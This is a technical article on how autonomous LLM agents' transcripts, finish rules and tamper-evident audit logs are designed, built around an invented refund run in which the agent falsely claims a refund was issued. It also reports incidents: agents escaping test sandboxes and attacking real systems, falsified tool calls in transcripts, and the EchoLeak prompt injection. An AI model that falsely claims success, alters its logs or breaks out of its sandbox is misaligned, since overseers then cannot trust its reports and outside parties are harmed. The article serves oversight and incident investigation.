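# Transcript Logging and Finish Rules for Autonomous LLM Agents

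## What transcripts and finish rules are

An autonomous LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a database query or a shell command, reads the result, and decides what to do next. Companies use these agents to write software, deal with customers, and probe computer systems for weaknesses. A single job can take dozens of tool calls or run for many hours, and nobody watches every step. The people responsible for the agent therefore depend on a transcript, which is an ordered record of what the agent did, and finish rules, which set when its work ends and with what status. They have to set up both before the agent starts.

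### The parts of an agent and its record

The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the *harness* or scaffolding, passes it inputs, executes its tool calls and ends the loop. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together, and a fault can be in either. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a programming agent that fails to fix a bug because it never sees all the error messages in the terminal.

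A *tool call* is a request by the model that the harness execute something. The harness may carry out the request, refuse it, or try and fail, so a record of the request alone doesn't prove that it was carried out.

A *run* is one attempt by one agent at one task, from the first input to the end of the loop. Evaluators often call it a "trial". The *transcript*, also called a trace or trajectory, is the ordered record of a run's inputs, model outputs, tool calls, tool results and, where available, the model's reasoning. It differs from the text the model can read at a given moment. On long runs, Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, replaces older messages with a summary when that text nears its size limit, and instructions from early in the run may be lost. If a developer archives the full text first, the record will include material the model could no longer read when it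 made later decisions.

*Environment state* is what is true in the systems the agent acts on, checked independently of what the agent says. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent writes "Your flight has been booked" at the end of a transcript, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) likewise test progress reports by determining the true stage of a task from the environment before they look at the model's answer.

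A *completion claim* is the agent's own statement or signal that the task is done. It may be a sentence to a customer, a call to a function named "done", or a value the agent writes to a status field. A *finish rule* is an explicit condition for ending a run, paired with the *terminal status* the run then receives, such as verified success, declared impossible, budget exhausted or stopped from outside. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls a run a *false success* when the environment state contradicts the completion claim. In an *honest failure*, the task also remains undone, but the agent says so.

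### The agent loop

In the outline below, R marks each point where the harness writes a record, and E marks each point where the run can end.

```
record(task, model, tools, limits)               # R1  opening record
context = instructions + task
loop:
    if turns or spending have reached the limit:
        status = "budget exhausted"; exit loop   # E1
    if an operator has sent a stop signal:
        status = "stopped from outside"; exit    # E2
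    output = model(context)
    record(output)                               # R2  text, tool calls, any reasoning
    if output contains no tool call:
        status = "completed"; exit loop          # E3  taken as a completion claim
    context = context + output
    for each call in output:
        result = execute(call)
        record(call, result)                     # R3  what came back
        context = context + result
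record(status, final text, cost)                 # R4  closing record
```

Anthropic's toolkit follows this pattern closely. It emits a message with the run's metadata at the start, a message for each block of model output and each tool result, and a closing message with the final text, token usage, cost and an identifier. The documentation gives the example of a request to fix some failing tests. In the first turn, the model runs the tests and gets three failures. In the second, it reads two files. In the third, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which pass. In the fourth, it writes a closing sentence and calls no tool, which ends the loop. A limit of two turns would have stopped the run before the edit, with an error status and no closing sentence. If the developer sets no limit, the loop continues until the model finishes on its own.

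The weak point is line E3, where the harness writes the status "completed" after establishing only that the model made no further request. Wang and colleagues list many agent frameworks in which signals from the model directly influence the decision to continue or stop. The surrounding software can make that decision instead, but developers must write the logic anew for each task. In one run from a simulated telecom help desk, the task required a connection speed of at least 200 Mbps, and the measured speed was 27.5 Mbps. The model called the "done" function, and the software stopped the run with the goal unmet.

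An early form of the loop already had an explicit ending. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had a model alternate between a written thought, an action and an observation while it answered questions using Wikipedia. The model had three actions: `search[entity]`, `lookup[string]` and `finish[answer]`, the last of which delivered the answer and closed the task. *ReAct* also capped the loop at seven steps on one set of questions and five on another, because further steps did not improve the results. When the model reached the cap without an answer, one version of the system fell back on a majority vote among several chains of reasoning. The two endings that matter most today, a signal from the model and a limit from outside, were therefore both present in 2022. The stakes were lower, though, because a wrong `finish` produced a wrong answer on a benchmark with known answers and changed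 nothing in the world.

### An invented example: the $686 refund

The following case is invented, although the sum and the tone of the closing message come from an illustration of Advani's. An airline's agent has to cancel a booking and refund $686 to the customer's card. Its harness writes these lines:

```
01  09:14:02  run_start    task="cancel K7Q2ZD, refund 686.00 to card"  max_turns=20
02  09:14:05  tool_call    get_booking(ref=K7Q2ZD)
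03  09:14:05  tool_result  status=confirmed  paid=686.00  refundable=yes
04  09:14:09  tool_call    cancel_booking(ref=K7Q2ZD)
05  09:14:10  tool_result  ok  status=cancelled
06  09:14:13  tool_call    refund_card(ref=K7Q2ZD, amount=686.00)
07  09:14:43  tool_result  error=timeout  "no response from payment service"
08  09:14:47  tool_call    get_booking(ref=K7Q2ZD)
09  09:14:47  tool_result  status=cancelled
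10  09:14:52  model_text   "Your booking is cancelled and $686 has been refunded."
11  09:14:52  run_end      status=completed  reason=no_tool_call  turns=5
```

The cancellation worked, but the refund call failed after thirty seconds. The agent did not repeat it, and the airline's payment ledger contains no refund. Before closing, the agent checked only the booking, whose status was correct but did not show whether the money had been refunded. Line 10 is a completion claim that is true about the cancellation but false about the refund. Line 11 comes from the harness, which applied the rule at E3. The customer has no reason to complain until the card statement arrives, and the airline's own list of runs shows the job as completed. False successes made up 45 per cent of the failed airline runs that Advani classified.

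### Why the record and the rule need each other

The ledger also contained no refund at 09:14:30, but nothing was wrong then because the call was still open. Even after the error at line 07, the agent could have tried again or passed the case to a member of staff. The missing refund becomes a failure of the run only at line 11, when the agent can do nothing more about it and has told the customer that the money is on its way back. A finish rule defines when the run ends. Before then, a remark such as "the refund is done" may be a mistake that the agent corrects two steps later. Once the rule fires, someone can check the claim against the state of the world and expect the two to agree. If the agent's process crashes or runs on without limit, the transcript contains remarks about progress but no final claim to test.

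The transcript supplies some of the evidence the test needs. Suppose the airline's rule were stricter, and the harness recorded success only if a refund call had returned without error. Line 07 would then have blocked the status at line 11. But this rule works only if the harness keeps tool results. If it had stored only the messages to and from the customer, a reviewer would see a request and a confirmation, with no sign of a problem.

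Even the full transcript does not show whether the money moved, because the payment service may have sent it without returning an answer before the timeout. A person or program has to read the ledger to find out. The ledger, however, contains no record of the attempt at line 06 or of the message the customer received. Anthropic's sample evaluation for a refund agent uses both sources. It checks the environment for a resolved ticket and a processed refund, and it checks the tool calls to confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity, issued a refund of no more than $100 and sent a confirmation.

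### What happened, whether it was done, and why

Three questions about the refund run are easy to confuse: what happened, whether the task was done, and why the agent acted as it did. Lines 02 to 10 show what happened, if the harness logged faithfully. The booking database and the payment ledger show whether the task was done. It is unclear why the agent announced a refund. The model may have lost track of the error, taken the word "cancelled" at line 09 to cover the money too, or produced the sentence that usually ends such conversations. The harness in the example stored no *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model produces before it acts or answers. That text would have given an investigator more evidence, but it is also model output, and it can be wrong about the causes of the model's behaviour, just as line 10 was wrong about the refund.

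Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Advani describes work by Cao and colleagues on "corrupt success", where an agent reaches the correct end state after skipping a required policy check or fabricating a communication. Checking the database would not catch the fault, which only the record of the run's steps reveals. Failures also rarely have a single cause. Ezell and colleagues discuss an agent that sends a user's private data to a third party because of a prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions in material that the agent reads. The developer's weak input filtering and the web page containing the hostile text both contributed to the leak, but the agent's own error in understanding or decision was a more immediate cause. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools it used so that they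 can tell such factors apart. The transcript of a single run provides only part of this information.

### Two sets of cases from 2026

In July 2026, agents undergoing internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had found a way to leave each other notes on an internal server for software packages. From July 8 they exploited a flaw in that server to reach the internet, where they collected exposed credentials. Between July 11 and 13 they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. They did all this to find solutions to their test exercises. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI noticed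 suspicious activity in its own systems on July 19, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the link on July 21. The evaluation organisation METR and Redwood Research then examined the agents' behaviour as outside reviewers.

The other set comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four incidents across seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In every run, the prompt told a Claude model that it had no internet access and asked it to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its target's, and an internal research model broke into third-party systems but stopped once it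 recognised that they were real. In July, Anthropic had attributed these three incidents to the models' apparent belief that everything was simulated. In September, it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their own statements. The fourth incident, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model accidentally put its target out of reach, which made the task impossible, and then tried eight times to exit but could not. It then looked for other routes and attacked a stranger's machine. The run ended when the model had used up its token budget, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic conferma un quarto attacco effettuato da Claude*.

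## Choosing what to record

An investigator can use only what somebody stored while the agent was working. The airline's booking database will still be readable a month after the refund run, but the text the model read before its last message will be gone unless the harness saved a copy. Developers therefore have to anticipate an investigator's likely questions and record the fields needed to answer them.

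### From questions to fields

The questions in the table come up after almost any failed run. The right-hand column applies them to the invented example of the $686 refund, where the call timed out but the agent told the customer the refund had gone through.

| Question | Fields that answer it | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model have in front of it? | Exact input to each model call: instructions, history, tool descriptions, any summary | Whether the timeout message was still there before the last reply |
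| What did it produce? | Full output: text, tool requests, any reasoning | The sentence announcing the refund |
| What did it ask a tool to do? | Tool name and version, arguments, an identifier for the call | `refund_card`, $686, booking K7Q2ZD |
| What came back? | The full result or error, and the form in which the harness passed it on | A timeout |
| When did each action happen? | Start and end times | Times to compare with the payment service's own log |
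| Which software was running? | Model version, harness version, settings | Whether other runs on the same version share the fault |
| Was the agent allowed to do it? | Permissions in force, credential used, person on whose behalf it acted | The agent's refund limit |
| Did anyone approve it? | The request, the answer, and what the approver saw | Whether a refund of this size needed a signature |
| Which other agents took part? | Identifiers of parent and child runs, messages between them | None |
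| What changed outside? | State of the affected systems before and after | Booking cancelled, no refund in the ledger |
| Why did the run end? | Terminal status and the rule that produced it | "Completed", because the model made no further tool call |

An investigator needs the exact input to each model call as well as the conversation log. If the harness had trimmed old tool results, including the timeout message, to save space just before the final call, the model would have written its closing sentence without that message in its input, and the harness would need the fix. If the message was still there, the model ignored or misread it. The conversation log looks the same in both cases. A harness may also shorten a long tool result before the model reads it, so an investigator needs both the original and the shortened text.

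A successful call shows only that the payment service accepted the credential, not that anyone had authorised this agent to use it for this purpose. The permission fields are therefore needed even when a call succeeds, though they are easy to forget. Timestamps matter most when other information is missing, because they let an investigator match the agent's record to other systems' logs. This is harder with transcripts that lack timestamps, such as those from OpenAI's July incident.

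### Working back from causes

Ezell and colleagues reach a similar list by asking what can cause an incident. They start from a scheme used by aviation investigators, which runs from organisational influences through supervision and working conditions to the unsafe act. They likewise treat an agent incident as the end of a chain of causes, which they sort into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

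*System factors* are present before the agent receives a task. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the scaffolding, and the system prompt (the instructions a developer attaches to every use). In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok caused it to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. *Contextual factors* are specific to the task, such as an ambiguous request, an unavailable tool, or a web page with false content. For example, a support agent that normally looks up a customer's orders may give generic advice when the order system limits its requests.

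*Cognitive errors* are flaws in what the agent then does. Ezell and colleagues divide them into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. They use these terms for visible flaws in behaviour, without claiming that a model thinks as a person does. In the refund run, the agent may have overlooked the timeout (observation), assumed that "cancelled" covered the payment (understanding), or noticed the failure but closed the case anyway (decision-making). Each of these is a hypothesis, and the framework is meant to identify the information that would test it.

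That information comes in three kinds. *Activity logs* hold the inputs and outputs of the model, any second model that checks its answers, and the filters and parsing code around them. *System documentation and access* covers the exact model and system version, settings such as the random seed, a change log for each version and, for serious incidents, access to the scaffolding code or the model itself. *Tool information* covers what each tool could do, how the agent gained access to it, what it returned, and its state before, during and after use.

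Documentation is most clearly needed when no single transcript contains the cause of a behavior. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company later wrote that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the flattery. Transcripts would have shown the flattery, but tracing it to the changes required a record of what OpenAI had altered. Transcripts can also omit information about tools. If an agent works through a browser and the log consists of screenshots, they may not show that the user or agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

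Ezell and colleagues match each item to the causes it can help identify. Scaffolding logs help identify system factors, while user prompts and outside material such as web pages help identify contextual ones. For cognitive errors, they list the model's reasoning, its responses and actions, metadata such as timestamps, and the settings and access needed to run the episode again. But outside material matters for cognitive errors too, because an investigator cannot show that a model overlooked a message without knowing that the message was in its input.

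The paper applies its framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft then fixed. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Public advisories were enough to suggest a cause in each category, but not to establish whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for a legitimate request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To establish that, an investigator would need the email as the system ingested it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning. A change log for the defences would help show whether Microsoft's fix addressed the cause.

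Much of this material is sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues separate what goes into an incident report from what a developer keeps for investigators. The report can contain redacted logs, but developers should store complete inputs and outputs by default, for a period that takes account of cost and privacy.

### Where to capture activity

After choosing which fields to record, a developer has to decide where in the system to collect them. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and compares 16 approaches to logging by where they capture activity, what they keep and how they obtain it. The three locations it distinguishes are the whole execution, individual model or tool calls, and communication between agents or components. Logs of model calls and tool calls help answer different questions, so it is useful to separate them and work with four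 levels.

At the level of the *run*, the harness gives all events a common identifier and records how the run began and ended. Without that identifier, an archive may contain every call but not show which ones belonged to the same job. A *model call* record holds the input, the output, and usually the time and number of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). A *tool call* record holds the arguments and the result. The fourth level, the *message between agents*, needs a record at each end and an identifier that appears in both. Suppose the airline's booking agent hands refunds to a separate payments agent. Without a shared identifier, an investigator who finds two refund attempts can't tell which one answered the booking agent's request, even if both logs are otherwise perfect.

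Wang and colleagues find existing systems weakest at preserving the links between agents. The approaches they compare cover local activity well but record these links inconsistently. Their survey also divides log content into execution context, inputs and results, runtime metadata, reasoning, and permissions. Fewer systems record reasoning and permissions, because software can observe an input or a delay directly, whereas the agent has to expose its reasoning and somebody has to attach the relevant permission to each action.

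Later analysis can't fully recover what a log omits. One system in the survey, Watson, reconstructs an agent's probable reasoning from its inputs and outputs. This may help an engineer find a bug, but the agent never produced the reconstructed text, so an investigator who stores it beside the agent's own reasoning needs to label it clearly.

The method of capture also affects what a record contains. *Integrated instrumentation* sits inside the agent's own software. AgentTrace wraps the agent's Python functions so that each call is recorded. *Boundary interception* captures activity from outside, at a gateway, a network connection or the operating system. AgentSight places probes where encrypted traffic enters and leaves the program and where the program asks the operating system to act. Integrated instrumentation can record which step of the plan a command belonged to, but it depends on the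 software that contains it. An outside probe can also observe a process that the command started, but someone then has to work out which agent and step were responsible. Wang and colleagues found only a few approaches that combine the two methods.

### Who keeps the record when several agents work together

Usually, no single company controls all four levels. The agent's developer is best placed to build the logging, including records of tool parameters, outcomes and, where the model exposes them, rejected plans and the retrieved material that influenced a decision. The developer should also give users a way to inspect what the agent did on their behalf. The deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, adjusts the logging to its own risks, protects the logs and sets alerts on them. When several agents cooperate, whoever operates the *orchestration layer*, the software that distributes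 work among them, should keep their records coherent.

Suppose a supplier provides the airline's payments agent and the airline runs the orchestration layer. The airline would issue an identifier for the whole job, send it with the refund request and require the supplier's agent to attach it to every record. The supplier would still have to log its own agent's calls, but it could not link them to the customer's conversation by itself.

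The record should identify the agent instance that acted, its parent, and the person or organisation that delegated the task. Orchestration software may create an agent for one small task and remove it seconds later, so a permanent name like "the payments agent" doesn't identify the instance. If the agent uses an employee's login, the payment service will log the employee's name, and an investigator may be unable to separate the agent's actions from the employee's.

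Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 12 will require those systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This requirement is general, so developers still have to choose fields that suit their particular agent.

### What the common format includes

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises the data software emits about its own operation. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* offer a shared set of field names. The basic unit is the *span*, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a link to the operation that caused it. Invoking an agent, calling a model and executing a tool have separate operation names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a model-call span as one that generates a response or requests a tool call, so a tool request and its execution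 can appear as two linked records.

The conventions give each field a requirement level. For an agent invocation, only the operation name and the model provider are always required. An error type is required if the operation failed, and the agent's identifier and version are required if they are available. Token counts, temperature and the name of the model that actually responded are recommended. The instructions, input messages and output messages are "opt-in", meaning a developer has to switch them on, as are tool definitions in the later version of the conventions. A system can therefore follow the conventions without storing any of the text that the agent read or wrote.

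OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data, which is one good reason for that default. It permits software to filter or shorten messages, but requires recorded input messages to appear in the order the model received them. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, documents fields for the arguments and results of tool calls, and suggests that customers store very large content elsewhere and put a reference to it in the span.

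The `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` field records why the model stopped generating text, not whether the agent completed the task. A typical value is `stop`. The model call that produced the false refund message could have this value because the message ended normally. A developer therefore needs a separate field for the run's terminal status.

The standard fields also include little about authorisation. The technology company TinyFish observes that developers can use the agent's identifier, name and version to see which software ran, but auditors want to know who authorised it and under what constraints. Developers can add fields for this information, but other companies' tools may not recognise them.

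The names are still changing. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 of the conventions replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and version 1.41 added workflow invocations and separated remote agents from those running in the same process. OpenTelemetry advises that existing software on version 1.36 or earlier should not switch its default output yet. Two components of one system may therefore use different names for the same thing, and a search for the new name will miss records from the component that uses the old one. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and that they still had "Development" status and no official release on August 21. It is prudent to store the version of the conventions with every run.

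### Everything, metadata only, or a sample

*Recording everything* lets a developer answer the most questions but takes the most storage. Storage can grow faster than the run because a harness typically resends the accumulated history to the model at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens and the harness saves the complete input every time, 200 turns produce 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or 20.1 million tokens of stored input, of which only 200,000 are new. A developer can avoid most of the duplication by storing each message once and keeping an ordered list of the messages in each model call. This preserves the exact input only if the harness also saves every summary or shortened result that it substitutes for an original.

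Greptime reports that earlier OpenTelemetry conventions produced a separate event for each message, so long conversations generated so many events that engineers found them hard to search and connect. The 1.37 revision let developers store the message history together on a span or in a single event. Recording full content also leaves the company with a large collection of customer messages and tool parameters, which can be valuable to an intruder.

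*Metadata only* means keeping times, tool names, error types, token counts and statuses, but no text. It is small enough to keep for every run and exposes far less about customers. An operator can see that refund calls began to fail at 09:00, or that a new version takes twice as many turns, but can't see what the user asked for, whether the arguments were right or what the agent claimed at the end. An agent that refunded $6,860 instead of $686 would leave the same record of successful calls as one that refunded the right amount.

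*Sampling* keeps the full record of some runs and discards the rest. It works well for estimating how often a common fault occurs but poorly for investigating a particular complaint. If the airline keeps one run in twenty at random, it has a 5 per cent chance of holding the transcript behind a given complaint. For a fault that recurs, the chance of having at least one example after *k* occurrences is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which passes one half at the 14th occurrence and reaches 95 per cent only at the 59th. If two cooperating agents each sample independently at this rate, both will keep their records of the same job only once in 400 jobs. The orchestration layer should therefore make one decision for the whole job and pass it to every agent.

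When the harness decides what to keep also matters. OpenTelemetry lists attributes that can guide sampling and that software should supply when it creates a span, including the operation, provider and requested model. These are known before the operation's outcome, so to favour failed runs, the harness has to hold the full record temporarily and decide at the end. Even then, a filter that keeps only runs with a failed status would discard the $686 case, whose status was "completed". A filter that keeps runs with any failed tool call would retain that case, but would miss a run in which the agent announced a refund without attempting one.

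The airline could sensibly combine these methods by keeping metadata for every run and full content for every run with access to payments, whatever its status. For simple timetable enquiries, it could keep full content when a tool call fails, and also for a random sample of apparently clean runs to catch faults that produce no error. The choice then depends on what the agent can do, which the airline knows before the run begins.

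### The refund at three levels of detail

At the lowest level, the harness stores one line of metadata for the run:

```
agent=refunds  start=09:14:02  end=09:14:52  turns=5  status=completed
```

Nothing here distinguishes the run from a successful refund. The run took fifty seconds, which might look slow compared with other runs, but a busy booking system could explain that.

The second level adds metadata for each call:

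```
09:14:05  get_booking      under 1 s   ok
09:14:09  cancel_booking   1 s         ok
09:14:13  refund_card      30 s        error=timeout
09:14:47  get_booking      under 1 s   ok
09:14:52  model_text       finish=stop
09:14:52  run_end          status=completed
```

A reviewer can now see that the only refund call failed, that the agent never repeated it, and that the harness still marked the run as completed. That is enough to send the case to a member of staff. But the reviewer can't tell whether the run was a false success, because these six lines would be the same whether the agent claimed success or admitted the failure by writing, "I could not issue the refund; please contact our payments team."

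The third level restores the content:

```
09:14:13  refund_card(ref=K7Q2ZD, amount=686.00)
09:14:43  error=timeout  "no response from payment service"
09:14:52  "Your booking is cancelled and $686 has been refunded."
```

Only here does the claim itself become visible, along with the absence of any result to support it. A reviewer can conclude that the agent had no grounds for announcing a refund. Whether the announcement was false still depends on the payment ledger. The harness could close that gap by reading the ledger when the run ends and storing the answer as one more line:

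```
09:14:53  ledger_check  ref=K7Q2ZD  refunds=0
```

The line needs its own timestamp because a delayed payment could still appear at 09:20. The record would then show that the customer eventually received the money, but that the agent announced the refund before there was any evidence of it.

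## Guarding the record against gaps and alteration

A record with the right fields can still mislead an investigator if it has a *gap*, an *alteration* or a *false entry*, and each fault needs a different defence. In the refund run, the harness might have failed to log the refund call, leaving a gap. Or it might have logged the call correctly, and someone might have altered the record a week later by changing "timeout" to "ok". The record might also be complete and unaltered but contain a false entry, such as "$686 has been refunded", which was untrue when the agent wrote it.

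| Fault | How it arises | What prevents or reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | Logging is off, crashes, or doesn't cover the route the agent used | Capture outside the agent's reach, sequence numbers, a second source, planted test events |
| Alteration | Someone with write access edits, removes or reorders entries, or a disk fails | Append-only storage, a hash chain, a copy of the latest hash kept elsewhere |
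| False entry | The agent misreports, a tool returns a wrong result, or something falsifies a result before the harness logs it | A reading of the environment state, a second source |

### Capturing events outside the agent's reach

An agent that can run commands on the machine holding its log can often change the log. It may do so by accident, for example by deleting the file with a routine command to free disk space. Deliberate interference also happens. METR found falsified tool calls in more than 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it reviewed from OpenAI's July incident. The software that writes the log should therefore run on a different machine or under a different account, and the agent should have no credentials for it.

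*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system of this type. A separate service checks the agent's identity, decides whether to allow each tool call, and records every authentication outcome and decision in its audit log. The agent's machine holds neither the keys nor the policy. The log covers only calls that pass through the service. If the airline's agent also had a direct network connection to the payment system, it could issue a refund that the service would not record, so the airline would have to close that connection or log it separately.

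It also matters when the harness writes to the log. In the agent loop outlined earlier, the harness records a request before executing it. Suppose it crashes during the thirty-second wait for the payment service. If it has already sent the request to storage, an investigator will find a refund call without a result and know to check whether the money moved. The investigator would find no record of that call if the harness wrote a single line only after each call returned.

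Sequence numbers reveal entries lost between the harness and the log, provided the harness assigns each number when the event happens. If the harness numbers the refund call 6 and the log receives only 5 and 7, the gap shows that an entry is missing. If the log assigned numbers on arrival instead, the next event would become number 6 and there would be no gap. Neither method detects an event if the logging code never runs, because the event never gets a number.

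A developer also has to decide what the agent may do while logging is down. The airline could let timetable enquiries continue but refuse any refund until it has confirmation that the request was logged. Some customers would then wait for their money because of a logging fault. That delay seems reasonable for refunds, which are hard to reverse, but not for looking up a departure time.

### A setting that turned off the recording

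In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to stop Claude models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. A flag meant only for internal use had turned off the filters' blocking on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) quotes the company's Risk Report of August 14, which says that because of the flag, flagged traffic also "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges on these platforms between May 2025 and April 2026.

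These were chats rather than agent runs, but an agent's harness can have the same defect if one setting controls both a safeguard and the log of what the safeguard caught. The defect is hard to notice because an empty list of alerts looks the same whether nothing happened or logging was off. Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February, while the gap was open, and did not treat the feedback platforms as a source of risk in it. The company has since raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low.

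Anthropic could investigate afterwards because the flag had not also suppressed the raw transcripts. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every human turn from the period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The search came months later, so it could not have stopped a dangerous conversation, but it gave Anthropic some evidence about what the conversations contained.

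Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it think other similar problems were more likely to exist. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the company's plan to collect and centralise logs of all critical AI development activity and have AI analyse them. A central archive is easier to search, but it has the same gap if one platform never sends its logs.

### Append-only storage and the hash chain

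*Append-only storage* accepts new log entries but prevents changes to old ones. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* lists changeable storage without integrity controls among common mistakes. For logs that a company needs for compliance, it recommends the locked mode of Amazon's S3 storage service. The lock protects each entry from the moment it arrives, but someone who later receives a copy of the log can't tell from the copy alone whether the lock was on.

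A *hash chain* gives the recipient something to check. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a digest or simply a hash. The same text always gives the same digest, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. For SHA-256, the function that most of these systems use, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest. The chain computes each hash from the previous hash and the new entry:

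h_i = H(h_{i−1} || e_i)

Here e_i is the *i*-th entry, H is the hash function, and || means joining two pieces of text end to end. The chain needs a starting value h_0, which *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) sets to the fixed word "GENESIS". The software must write each entry in the same form every time, because an extra space would change the digest.

Four lines of the refund run produce the chain below. Real SHA-256 digests have 64 characters, so the example uses invented four-character values.

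```
i   entry e_i                                              h_i
0   (starting value)                                       GENESIS
1   09:14:13  tool_call    refund_card(K7Q2ZD, 686.00)     3f9a = H(GENESIS || e_1)
2   09:14:43  tool_result  error=timeout                   b07c = H(3f9a || e_2)
3   09:14:52  model_text   "... $686 has been refunded."   51e8 = H(b07c || e_3)
4   09:14:52  run_end      status=completed                c2d4 = H(51e8 || e_4)
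```

Suppose someone at the airline wants to blame the payment service and changes entry 2 from `error=timeout` to `ok`. A checking program starts from GENESIS and recomputes every hash. Entry 1 gives 3f9a, which matches the file. Entry 2 now gives, say, 88d1, but the file contains b07c, so the program reports a mismatch. Removing entry 2 would also cause a mismatch, because entry 3 would follow 3f9a and no longer produce 51e8. The checker in *aiAuthZ* distinguishes between missing sequence numbers, broken links and edited rows, which helps an investigator work out what happened.

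The forger can also replace b07c with 88d1. Entry 2 then passes, but entry 3 fails because its hash depends on entry 2's, so the forger has to recompute the hash of entry 3 and then that of the last entry. The forger can do this because the hash function is public and uses no secret key. After the three replacements the file is consistent again, with a final hash of, say, 7a90 instead of c2d4. The checker will accept it unless someone has kept c2d4 to compare against.

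Removing the last entries is even easier. If the forger deletes entries 3 and 4, the remaining hashes, 3f9a and b07c, are still correct and don't need to be recomputed, because no hash depends on later entries. The shortened record shows an agent that hit a timeout and stopped, with no trace of the promise to the customer. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* presents its chain as evidence against modification or deletion, but to detect deletions at the end, the checker also needs the expected final hash or number of entries. Requiring every run to have a closing record helps a little, because the shortened run would look unfinished, but the forger could add a new last line with the status "stopped from outside" and compute its hash.

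### Keeping the latest hash elsewhere

*Anchoring* fixes both weaknesses by copying the latest hash to a place where the people who control the log can't change it. If c2d4 is stored there, a file that ends in 7a90 or b07c won't match. *aiAuthZ* lets operators fetch the current hash and put it in locked storage or a transparency log, a public list that accepts only additions. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) periodically writes the latest hash to a blockchain.

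*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, points out that the interval between anchors determines how much recent history someone can remove unnoticed. Suppose the airline anchors its log every ten minutes, at 09:10 and 09:20. At 09:18, an intruder could delete the whole refund run without contradicting the 09:10 anchor, and the 09:20 anchor would then confirm the shortened log. If the run were still in the log at 09:20, deleting it a minute later would be detectable because the log would no longer match that anchor. *AuthGuard-R* suggests anchoring after every privileged action where the risk is high and once per mission in a low-risk simulator. For the airline, that could mean anchoring after every refund call and again at the end of each run, to protect the closing message too.

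It also matters who holds the anchor. *Agent Flight Recorder* observes that common monitoring platforms assume the operator is cooperative. That is reasonable when an engineer is looking for a bug, but less so in a dispute between the airline and its customer, where the airline would benefit from losing entry 3. If the airline keeps both the log and the anchor, the customer has to trust it. Emailing the hash to an outside auditor every hour would remove most of that problem without a blockchain. *Signatures* protect against intruders. The log writer signs each entry with a private key, so an intruder without the key can't produce valid replacements, although the company that owns the key still can.

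No common rule yet requires these safeguards. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which covers logging, does not require cryptographic evidence of tampering. It also cites a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, for an agent audit format with SHA-256 chaining and optional signatures.

Delay and storage are weak reasons to leave the chain out. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a measured median delay of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage per event. At that rate, a run with a thousand events would add about half a megabyte and roughly 0.05 seconds in total, less time than a model takes to write a sentence. The record is small because it contains mainly identifiers, labels and hashes, with a pointer to the full text in ordinary storage. If that text changes, its hash no longer matches. The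 hash also proves that something is missing if the text is lost, but can't restore it.

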